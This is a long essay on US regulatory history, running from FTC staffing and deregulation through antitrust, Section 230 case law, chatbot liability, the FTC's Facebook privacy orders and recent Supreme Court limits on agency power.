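Staff numbers recovered to 1,292 in 2024 and then fell to 1,225 in 2025, according to the latest FTC table. National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026) reports that Congress approved $383.6 million and 1,100 staff for fiscal 2026. That staff is 37 percent smaller than in 1979, though the economy is much larger. The agency has asked for 1,183 staff in 2027. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier told a House panel that 1,100 would be enough because the FTC had moved away from writing rules, according to the journalist Jody Godoy.

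### Cheaper flights and cost-benefit review

While the FTC was fighting over cereal advertising, Congress was abolishing older controls that had much less to do with protecting the public. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares on flights between states and decided which airlines could enter the market. It had no power over flights within a single state, and airlines flying within California and Texas charged about half as much for trips of similar length. Senator Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, publicised the difference at hearings in 1975. Consumer advocates and free-market economists supported him, while most of the big airlines objected.

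President Carter signed a law in 1978 that phased out federal controls on airline fares and routes, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had run them, closed at the end of 1984. In 1980 he signed a similar law for trucking, over the opposition of established trucking companies and the drivers' union. Federal permits had limited which goods truckers could carry and which routes they could take, so some drove home empty.

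The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1986 that airline deregulation was worth about $6 billion a year to travellers, in 1977 dollars. But several airlines went bankrupt, many workers took pay cuts, and later mergers left four companies with most domestic traffic. Congress had removed controls on prices and routes but kept federal safety rules for aircraft and pilots, so the success of airline deregulation is weak evidence against safety rules for AI.

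President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of February 1981 did affect safety rules. Where the law left agencies a choice, the order barred them from regulating unless the expected benefits to society exceeded the costs. An agency planning a rule that would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more had to send an analysis to the White House budget office, which could delay the rule by asking questions. Independent commissions such as the FTC were exempt, but the 1980 Act had already required the FTC to prepare similar analyses. President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 and kept most of the process, but required only that benefits "justify" the costs.

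Critics of cost-benefit review point out that companies can document what a rule will cost them, while many benefits have no market price. In 1978, for example, nobody could have put a reliable price on a four-year-old's misplaced trust in a cartoon mascot, though an advertiser could have calculated its lost sales. Even so, the method does not always favour industry. In 1985 officials at the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that removing most of the lead from petrol would bring benefits worth several times its cost, and the Reagan administration adopted the stricter limit.

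### Antitrust and services that cost nothing

Antitrust law changed in the same years. In 1966 the Supreme Court had blocked a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains with a combined share of only 7.5 percent of local sales, partly out of concern for small shops. Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, attacked such decisions in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that courts were protecting inefficient businesses at their customers' expense, and that antitrust law should have a single goal, which he called consumer welfare. The Supreme Court quoted his phrase the next year. Under this standard, judges usually ask whether a merger or practice is likely to raise prices, reduce output or make products worse.

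Judges have most often looked at prices, which are easy to measure but of little use in assessing a free service. To work out which products compete, officials commonly imagine that one company controls a group of products and raises the price by 5 percent. If the company would lose money because too many customers would leave, the group is too narrow and officials add more products. This method doesn't work for a free search engine or social network, because 5 percent of zero is zero.

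Users of free services give up their attention and personal data instead of money. Suppose a social network shows 10 minutes of advertisements an hour, buys its only close competitor and then shows 15. The price is still zero, but users now spend 50 percent more time on advertisements. Free chatbots raise the same problem.

Defenders of the consumer-welfare standard reply that it has always covered quality as well as price. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists better quality, greater choice and innovation among the benefits of competition. In the social network example, officials could ask whether users would leave if the company showed 5 percent more advertisements. A federal judge accepted evidence of this kind in 2024, when he ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. He cited an internal Google study that found the company could make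 its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue.

The reply is right in principle, but quality is harder to prove. People disagree about whether personalised advertising makes a service better or worse, and the government carries the burden of proof. The consumer-welfare standard also leaves out harms that are not about consumers, such as a company's political influence. In 2022 the FTC's Democratic majority abandoned the standard for cases about unfair methods of competition, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *What Does the New Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Mean for Antitrust?* The courts still applied it, which limited what the agency could achieve.

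### Why the country turned against regulation

Beales and Timothy Muris, who chaired the FTC from 2001, argue in *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* that the agency brought its troubles on itself and that Congress and the *Post* were reacting to real excess. CEI, the think tank that published it, favours deregulation. In the 1970s the FTC sued the biggest oil and cereal companies, considered breaking up General Motors, and proposed rules for one industry after another. Beales gives the example of a rule that would have made advertisers of non-prescription medicines use only the wording the FDA required on labels, though nobody had checked whether other wording hurt anyone. Pertschuk had even suggested using the unfairness power against polluters and tax cheats.

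Herrine gives a very different account in *Historicizing Consumer Protection*. He argues that Congress spent most of the 1970s complaining that the FTC was too slow and cautious, and that the children's rule grew out of that pressure. Businesses then organised against the rule on a scale the agency had never faced, at a time when inflation had made voters doubt the government. He adds that the *Post* did not tell its readers how much it depended on advertising, or that its parent company owned television stations.

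Some evidence suggests that the public liked the idea. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Advertising Deregulation* (Pertschuk, 1982) cites a 1979 Harris poll in which 78 percent supported a ban on advertising sugary products to children, and 72 percent a ban on all advertising to children under eight. The television network ABC commissioned the poll and stood to lose money from a ban, so it had no reason to exaggerate the support. But people can support a ban without caring enough to defend the agency pursuing it, and a short poll question does not mention the cost to children's programmes.

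The 1980 Act is better evidence for Herrine. Congress could have stopped only the children's rule, but it also protected insurers, farm cooperatives and the owners of famous trademarks, several of which the FTC had been investigating or suing. Shortly before the Act passed, the agency dropped its attempt to cancel the trademark "Formica". Organised business pressure explains this list much better than public anger about paternalism does. Overreach helps explain why the FTC had so few defenders, and its staff's difficulty in writing a workable rule suggests that the criticism was partly fair.

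Neither account explains the deregulation of airlines and trucking, where Congress acted against the wishes of many regulated companies because the old rules had kept prices high. The long fight to open up AT&T's network was further evidence that regulation could fail in this way. These failures probably made the public more willing to believe that other regulation was wasteful too, including rules that had nothing to do with prices or entry.

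When Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, the FTC had 939 staff, just over half its 1979 total, and its lawyers seldom used the unfairness power.

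## Section 230 and self-regulation on the early internet

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that other people supply. Congress passed it to solve a fairly narrow problem created by two New York judges, whose rulings had made it legally safer for a service to ignore what its users posted than to remove the worst of it.

### The penalty for moderating

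CompuServe, one of the first big online services, carried an outside company's newsletter called Rumorville. Rumorville described a planned competitor as a scam, and the competitor's owners sued CompuServe for libel. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), Judge Peter Leisure compared the service to a bookshop. Unlike a newspaper, which is responsible for libels in its own pages, a bookseller is liable only for libels it knew or had reason to know about. CompuServe won because it had not seen the newsletter before it went online.

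Its rival Prodigy marketed itself to families. It published rules for its bulletin boards, used software to screen out offensive words and appointed "board leaders" who could delete messages. In 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy argued that users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many for anyone to read. Justice Stuart Ain ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that Prodigy was still a publisher because it had chosen to control content. He thought customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the extra risk.

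Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit that October after Prodigy expressed regret, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). Ain's ruling did not bind other courts, but a cautious lawyer in 1995 could easily have advised a service to stop moderating.

### What Congress wrote

In June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 for a proposal by James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, to make it a crime to put indecent material online where children could see it. Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wanted services and parents to do the filtering instead. In August the House adopted their amendment by 420 votes to 4. Cox (2020) recalls that nobody spoke against it. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 included both measures.

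Section 230 gives online services two main protections (*47 U.S.C. § 230(c)-(e)*, 1996). The first is that a service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The second protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material.

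The current text of Section 230, in PolicyRisk's *§230 Protection for Private Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material*, has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and the privacy of communications. Congress added another for sex trafficking in 2018. States can enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230 but not those that conflict with it, so it preempts many state lawsuits. A service has no protection for content it helped create or develop.

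### Kenneth Zeran's telephone

The wording of Section 230 did not settle whether a service is liable when it learns that a post is false and leaves it up. In April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" and gave Kenneth Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement. AOL promised to remove it, but new ones kept appearing, and by the end of the month he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes.

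Zeran sued AOL for being too slow to remove defamatory posts about him. He argued that Section 230 protected services only from liability as publishers, so AOL was still liable, like a bookseller, for a libel it knew about. Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected this in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), reasoning that defamation law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher. He also thought that liability after notice would defeat Section 230's purpose. A service would have to investigate every complaint or, more easily, delete whatever anyone complained about. It would also have a reason not to screen posts, since it might learn of a libel by doing so. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and other courts largely followed Wilkinson.

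Suppose an anonymous user of a bulletin board falsely accuses a plumber named Doyle of stealing from customers' homes, which costs Doyle $30,000 in lost work. Whether Doyle can recover anything from the service depends on what the service did and when.

| What the service did | Under *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* | Under Section 230 after *Zeran* |
|---|---|---|
| Did not moderate and had no reason to know of the post | Not liable | Not liable |
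| Did not moderate and ignored Doyle's complaint | Could be liable as a distributor | Not liable |
| Deleted obscene posts but missed this one | Could be liable as a publisher | Not liable |
| Deleted obscene posts and ignored Doyle's complaint | Could be liable as a publisher | Not liable |
| Had an employee write the post | Could be liable as the author | Could be liable as the author |

Doyle can still sue the person who wrote the post, but first has to find out who it was. If the user gave a false name and the service kept no useful records, Doyle has nobody to sue.

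A 1998 law treats copyright differently. To be protected from copyright claims over its users' posts, a service must remove infringing material when the owner complains. If the post included a photograph that Doyle had taken, Doyle could get the photograph removed, but the service could leave up the accusation of theft.

### Industry leads, Congress loses its advisers

The Clinton administration similarly favored self-regulation for online business generally. Its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published in July 1997, began from the principle that the private sector should lead. It said governments should avoid undue restrictions, keep any necessary laws simple and predictable, and try to make rules work across borders. They should not assume that rules written for telephones and broadcasting suited the internet.

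The *Framework* still supported laws on copyright and electronic contracts, and warned that the government might have to act on privacy if companies did not. To see whether companies were acting, the FTC examined about 1,400 websites in 1998 and found that only 14 percent told visitors anything about how they used personal information. By 2000 most sites posted some kind of notice, but only about a fifth met the agency's basic standards for notice, choice, access and security. Three of the five commissioners then asked Congress for a privacy law. Congress had already passed one for children under 13, but it never passed a general one.

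Congress had also closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on scientific and technical questions. The office had about 140 permanent staff, cost about $22 million a year and had produced some 750 studies. Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 had promised to cut the legislature's spending. They argued that the office worked too slowly and duplicated the work of other bodies, and it closed that September.

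It is hard to show that closing the Office of Technology Assessment changed internet policy. The office could only advise, and the Senate had passed Exon's proposal before the office closed. According to Cox, 52 percent of the senators who voted for the proposal had no internet connection. But Congress later had to judge recommendation algorithms and AI models with less technical help of its own, which made it more dependent on agencies, outside experts and companies. The Government Accountability Office has since taken over some of the office's work.

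### Constitutional limits

Some rules would be unconstitutional even without Section 230. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down Exon's ban on indecent material because it would also have kept adults from speech they had a right to see. The government had argued for the looser standard applied to broadcasting. The justices refused, partly because the internet had no shortage of channels and its users were less likely than television viewers to come across material by accident.

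The ruling also altered Congress's bargain, which had paired protection for online services with criminal penalties for indecent material. The Court removed most of the penalties but left the protection in place.

The Court later limited other kinds of regulation. In 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children and a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. In 2017 it rejected a North Carolina law that kept registered sex offenders off social media.

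*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless wrote for the majority that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own rules, much as a newspaper editor does. A state cannot force the company to change the mix of posts simply to make it more balanced. Kagan left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users click on.

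The First Amendment can limit disclosure rules too. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A rule requiring companies to report how many accidents their products caused might be easier to defend, because it would not require them to take a position on a controversial subject.

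Courts have recently allowed more rules that protect children. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The next year it let Texas start requiring parental consent before minors download apps, as Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand* reports. But *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in July 2026 judges blocked a separate Texas law that would have made platforms monitor and filter content. Based on these cases, laws that regulate children's access have a better chance in court than laws that tell companies what to publish, which will probably be struck down.

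### How much of this did Congress choose?

Congress deliberately overruled *Stratton Oakmont*. It also wrote into the statute that it wanted an internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", so the preference for light rules came from Congress, not from judges. It is much less clear whether Congress meant to protect a service that knows a post is unlawful.

Adam Candeub, a law professor who served in the first Trump administration, argues in *Returning the Communications Decency Act to Its Text and Purpose* (2022) that courts have read Section 230 more broadly than Congress intended. He notes that members of Congress, when discussing the law, talked almost entirely about helping services remove pornography. In his view, the first protection merely wrote the rule for booksellers into the statute, and *Zeran* turned it into protection for companies that knowingly distribute unlawful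 material. He also objects to courts that use the first protection to dismiss claims over a platform's own decisions to ban users, which he thinks only the second, narrower protection should cover. Justice Clarence Thomas raised similar doubts in 2020.

A House committee did endorse *Zeran* in a 2002 report, and Congress has since amended Section 230 without restoring general liability after notice. But a committee in 2002 could not settle what Congress had meant in 1996, and Cox himself thinks some courts went too far by protecting platforms that seemed complicit in illegal conduct. The fairest reading is that Congress chose to protect moderation and judges extended that protection to platforms that did nothing after a complaint, though Congress has mostly accepted the extension.

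### A fair trade?

Cox defends the law on the principle that people should answer for what they create. A service with millions of users can't check whether every accusation is true, and Doyle would have as much reason to complain about a true accusation of theft as a false one. Making the service liable for its users' lies would therefore lead it to remove a great deal of truthful speech.

Goldman (2026) argues in *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary* that Section 230's main benefit is procedural, because a judge can dismiss a weak case before the two sides pay lawyers to exchange documents and question witnesses. A large company could survive those costs, but someone who runs a small forum might delete a challenged post to avoid them. The First Amendment would defeat many of the same claims, but usually later and less predictably.

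R Street's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 3* (2026) adds an economic argument for Section 230. The think tank, which favours limited regulation, credits the law with letting small start-ups grow into world-leading companies. It cites an industry association's estimate that repeal would cost investors at least $2.2 trillion. That figure measures the law's value to shareholders, and some of that value may come from harms that other people bear. It's also hard to separate the law's effect on start-ups' growth from the effects of cheap computers, venture capital and a large home market.

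Critics reply that the law leaves some victims with no remedy. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend allegedly used fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr to send about 1,100 men to Herrick's home and workplace looking for sex. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about a hundred times. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case, largely because of Section 230. Herrick had told Grindr what was happening, so it could have helped him without reading every message on its service.

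Candeub also compares platforms with older communications companies. A telephone company was not responsible for what callers said, but it had to serve everyone on equal terms. A newspaper can refuse to print an article but can be liable for those it prints. Social media companies can choose what to carry without accepting either the telephone company's duty to serve everyone equally or the newspaper's liability.

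Experience with copyright partly supports both sides. YouTube and other services grew very large while removing material on request, so responding to complaints is not impossible, as Wilkinson feared it would be. But in 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found that nearly a third of a large sample of automated copyright requests were questionable. False accusations would be even harder to judge than copied films, because a service rarely knows whether, for example, a plumber did what a customer alleges.

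Section 230 was a good answer to *Stratton Oakmont*, but *Zeran* extended it too far. A better law would require services to act on complaints about harms they can recognise, such as impersonation or threats, and would penalise false complaints. Congress took a step in this direction in 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

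The 2018 sex-trafficking exception to Section 230 is a less encouraging example. Its main target was Backpage, a website full of advertisements for sex, but federal agents seized the site under existing criminal law days before President Trump signed the bill. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once. Meanwhile, Craigslist closed its personal advertisements section, and many sex workers said they had lost safer ways to find and screen clients.

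### Design and recommendations

Since 2021 the most successful challenges to Section 230 immunity have concerned the design of a service rather than the content its users posted. Snapchat, for example, once had a filter that let users display their speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the app to record their speed. Their parents claimed that Snap knew many users believed they would be rewarded for exceeding 100 miles an hour.

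In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed the parents to sue. It reasoned that Snap could have removed the filter without changing or deleting anything a user had posted, so the claim did not treat Snap as a publisher. The parents still had to prove that the filter was badly designed and caused the crash.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's algorithmic recommendation of a user's video was TikTok's own speech. The algorithm had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, who died trying to copy it. Relying on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the court reasoned that if the First Amendment protects a platform's selection of posts as the platform's expression, then that selection is not merely information from someone else.

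Goldman objects that every publisher selects and arranges content, so this reasoning effectively repeals Section 230 in the states the Third Circuit covers. He is right about the decision's likely reach. The reasoning is also doubtful, because a newspaper's choice of readers' letters is its own expression, but the letters still come from readers. Two other appeals courts, the Second Circuit in 2019 and the Fourth Circuit in 2025, ruled that Section 230 protected Facebook's recommendations. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

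*Lemmon* offers a more workable distinction, although many cases are less clear than a speed filter. Endless scrolling might keep a teenager online too long whatever the posts contain, but it has no effect without posts to scroll through. After juries found against social media companies in March 2026, Meta argued that one plaintiff had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports.

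In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit also weakened the procedural benefit that Goldman values. It treated Section 230 as a defence to liability, not as immunity from being sued, so a company that loses an early motion generally can't appeal straight away. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that Meta can afford a long case but smaller services will remove lawful posts to avoid one. Services can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a case early, so the ruling matters most when the judge wrongly refuses.

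### Bills to end the protection

In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law. Eight other senators from both parties joined them (U.S. Senate, *Sunset Section 230 Act*, 2025). Durbin said the deadline would force technology companies to negotiate, and that victims could otherwise take them to court (Senator Graham's office, 2025).

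The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on Section 230 in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026) reports. But Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546* lists no action on that bill after it was introduced and referred to the committee. The bill will expire when Congress ends in early January 2027. Goldman believes a repeal bill would pass easily if leaders allowed a vote.

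Some of the bill's supporters also want narrower legislation. Medill News Service reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, when asked about the bill's chances, said he would like a vote on the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved another bill, the Stop CSAM Act, which would let victims sue platforms that knowingly host child sexual abuse material.

Full repeal would bring back the legal uncertainty of 1995. Experts told The Washington Times (2026) that platforms might respond by removing far too much or by giving up moderation. Judges might not follow *Stratton Oakmont*, since New York's highest court ruled in 1999, without relying on Section 230, that Prodigy was not the publisher of messages it had not reviewed. But services would spend years finding out how courts would rule. The narrower bills have a better chance of helping victims without putting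 every forum at risk.

### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Doyle is honest. If the chatbot quotes the old bulletin-board post and links to it, the developer has a good argument that another person provided the information, as with a search result. If the chatbot invents a burglary conviction, nobody else provided that information. A summary that turns "customers suspect Doyle" into "Doyle steals" falls between these two cases.

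Those who think Section 230 does not apply to invented text rely on its definition of a content provider, which includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. A developer trains the model and decides how it should respond, and the model composes the text. Cox and Wyden have both said they did not mean to protect such output. During oral argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect text generated by AI, though a remark from the bench has no legal force.

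The opposing argument is that a model builds its answers from text that other people wrote, in response to a user's request. The statute's definition of a covered service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a chatbot does all of these. This argument works reasonably well for quotations and close summaries, but it fails for an invented burglary conviction because no other provider had made that claim. A user who asks a chatbot to write a lie about Doyle and then posts it would be responsible for the lie, but the developer might share responsibility for creating it.

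Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that courts should hold developers responsible for the harm their chatbots cause. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed removing any Section 230 protection against claims involving generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a full debate.

Even without Section 230, a plaintiff still has to prove the claim. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

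## The Federal Trade Commission, Facebook and the loss of agency powers

Section 230 protects an online service from liability for what its users post, but it does not cover the service's own promises. When Facebook told people they could limit who saw their information and then shared it more widely, the FTC could treat the promise as a deceptive practice. Since 2011, the agency has pursued Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), first over privacy and later over monopoly too. During those years, the Supreme Court took away several powers that the FTC and other agencies had relied on.

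### A privacy order without a fine

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of a series of deceptive practices. In December 2009, for example, the company had made friend lists public even for users who had chosen to hide them. It also let users restrict their posts to friends without making clear that apps their friends installed could collect those posts.

Facebook accepted a consent order that became final in August 2012. The company agreed not to misrepresent its privacy settings, to get users' express consent before sharing information more widely than those settings allowed, and to run a privacy programme that an outside assessor would examine every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't seek one for a first deceptive practice, but the agency can seek penalties if a company then breaks its order.

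Four months later, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page that had warned users about their friends' apps, although the apps were still collecting users' information. One of them was a personality quiz by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University. About 270,000 people installed it, and through them Kogan obtained data on as many as 87 million users, most of whom had never seen the quiz. He passed much of the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

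Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015. It asked Kogan and the consultancy to delete the data but did not tell the users. The outside assessor, the accounting firm PwC, examined Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively. The FTC opened its investigation only in March 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee described the scheme to reporters.

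### Five billion dollars

In July 2019 the FTC voted three to two to settle charges that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted a new 20-year order, which a federal judge approved in April 2020.

The new order required Facebook to create a privacy committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could not dismiss these directors by himself, although he controlled most of the shareholder votes. Only the committee could remove the company's privacy compliance officers. Staff had to review the privacy risks of each new product and record the result. The assessor had to test the controls independently instead of relying mainly on what managers said.

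Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and once a year that the company complies with the whole order. Anyone who knowingly signs a false certificate risks personal civil and criminal penalties. This liability is much narrower than that under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in food law, because an executive who does not know about a violation has committed no offence.

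The penalty was 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, or about 33 days' sales, and 23 percent of that year's profit. But Facebook had been under the 2012 order for years, and the penalty was only about 3 percent of its revenue from 2013 to 2018. Nobody has established how much of that revenue came from the violations.

The three Republican commissioners defended the settlement by pointing out that the penalty was almost 20 times larger than any previous privacy penalty in the world. Britain's data regulator had fined Facebook £500,000 over Cambridge Analytica, the most the law then allowed. They also argued that a court would probably have awarded less after years of litigation and would not have reorganised the company's board.

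The two Democrats, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, dissented. Chopra argued that Facebook had broken its promises because it makes money by collecting data to target advertisements, and that the new order did not change this business. Slaughter would have sued both the company and Zuckerberg. Both objected that the settlement released Facebook and its officers from any other claim that they had broken the 2012 order before 12 June 2019. Shareholders later sued Facebook's directors, alleging that they had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg, and the two sides settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial.

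The majority was probably right that a court would not have awarded more. The dissenters had the better argument about the release, since the public could not know what violations the FTC was forgiving. The duties may have had more effect than the fine. Meta says it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme by early 2025, although that doesn't prove that users' information is safer.

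In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found gaps in the programme, and proposed to stop Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta sued to stop the proceeding, arguing that the FTC could not act as both prosecutor and judge, that the company was entitled to a jury, and that the law unconstitutionally protected the commissioners from dismissal. Judges refused to halt the proceeding while the suit continued, but the Supreme Court has since accepted the argument about dismissal and, for some penalties, the argument about juries.

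### Two monopoly cases and no break-up

The FTC also tried to undo Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram and 2014 purchase of WhatsApp, both of which it had reviewed and allowed at the time. In December 2020 it sued, claiming that Facebook had bought the two companies to protect a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family.

On 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC had left TikTok and YouTube out of its definition of the market, and Boasberg thought they belonged in it. Americans spent 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent much of the rest watching videos from strangers, as they do on TikTok. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025, people used Meta's apps more. With the video apps included, Meta's share of the market was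 too small to be a monopoly.

The FTC had sued under a section of its statute that applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg therefore asked whether Meta had a monopoly in 2025, not whether it had one when it bought Instagram. A regulator that waits eight years to sue, and then five more for a judgment, may lose because the market has changed. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

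The Justice Department did better against Google but also failed to get a break-up. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. The department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but on 2 September 2025 Mehta refused, finding that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. He banned exclusive contracts, including for Google's Gemini chatbot, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. Google may still pay for default placement, but Mehta later limited those contracts to a year.

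Mehta was cautious partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search, and he did not want to guess how that market would develop. His ban on exclusive contracts may help other AI developers reach phone users. It is still a modest remedy for a company found to have broken the law for more than a decade. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

### Refunds after AMG Capital

The FTC could seek billions in the privacy case because Facebook was already under an order. It is harder for the agency to obtain money for a first offence, and the Supreme Court made it harder still in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

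Scott Tucker ran companies that made short-term loans online. A customer who borrowed $300 might reasonably have understood from the loan documents that they would repay $390, but could end up paying $975 because the loan renewed automatically. The FTC sued, and a judge ordered Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion, mostly for refunds.

Section 13(b) of the FTC's statute lets the agency ask a federal court for a "permanent injunction". Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) recounts that the agency had gone straight to court under this section for decades. All nine Supreme Court justices held that the section does not authorise refunds. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that an injunction stops future conduct, and that Congress had provided for refunds in another section, with conditions that the FTC avoided by going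 straight to court. That other section usually requires the FTC to win an order in its own proceedings first, and then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

The decision was a reasonable reading of the statute, but it lets a company keep money it obtained by misleading people if the deception was not plainly dishonest. The House passed a bill to restore the power that July, but the Senate never voted on it. The FTC can still recover large sums where Congress has written a more specific law. In 2025, it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon under a statute on online subscriptions.

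### Major questions and the end of deference

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) limits what an agency can regulate under an old statute. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to cut carbon emissions from power plants, partly by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. It relied on a 1970 law that allowed limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held, by six votes to three, that those words did not let the agency decide how much coal the country should burn. It said an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress uses broad words because it cannot foresee every problem.

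Two years later, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a challenge to a federal rule that required herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, at up to about $710 a day. The law allowed observers but did not specify who would pay on these boats. The Court used the case to overrule *Chevron*, the precedent that had made judges defer to the FCC on broadband. Judges must now find the best reading of an unclear statute themselves, though they can still consider the agency's expertise.

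If the FTC declared in 2027 that releasing a powerful AI model without an outside safety test was an unfair practice, developers would argue that approval of AI models is a major question and that Congress never clearly authorized the FTC to decide it. They would probably win. The FTC would have a better chance with a narrower rule against false claims about safety tests, because Congress expressly told it to define deceptive practices. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged in *Loper Bright* that Congress can delegate such choices to an agency, within limits that judges enforce.

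### When a penalty needs a jury

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, imposed a $300,000 penalty on the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy after one of its in-house judges found that he had misled investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had a right to a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court based its decision on the penalty, which was meant to punish and so was the kind of remedy that courts of law traditionally imposed, and on the close resemblance between securities fraud and the old claim of fraud. The Court recognises an exception for "public rights", in areas such as immigration and taxes, but held that it did not apply.

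Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her *Jarkesy* dissent that the ruling could endanger more than 200 statutes. On 20 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit applied *Jarkesy* to the FTC, which had ordered the software company Intuit to stop advertising its tax service as free when many customers had to pay. Cleary Gottlieb's *Fifth Circuit Holds Deceptive Advertising Claims Must Be Adjudicated in Federal Court* (2026) reports that the judges compared deceptive advertising to fraud and held that the case belonged in court, not before an in-house judge, even though Intuit had not faced a fine.

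Combined with *AMG Capital*, this decision could leave the FTC with no way to win refunds in many ordinary cases, because the usual route to refunds starts with an in-house order. The Fifth Circuit covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. Most national companies could therefore choose that court, as Intuit did, though it is based in California.

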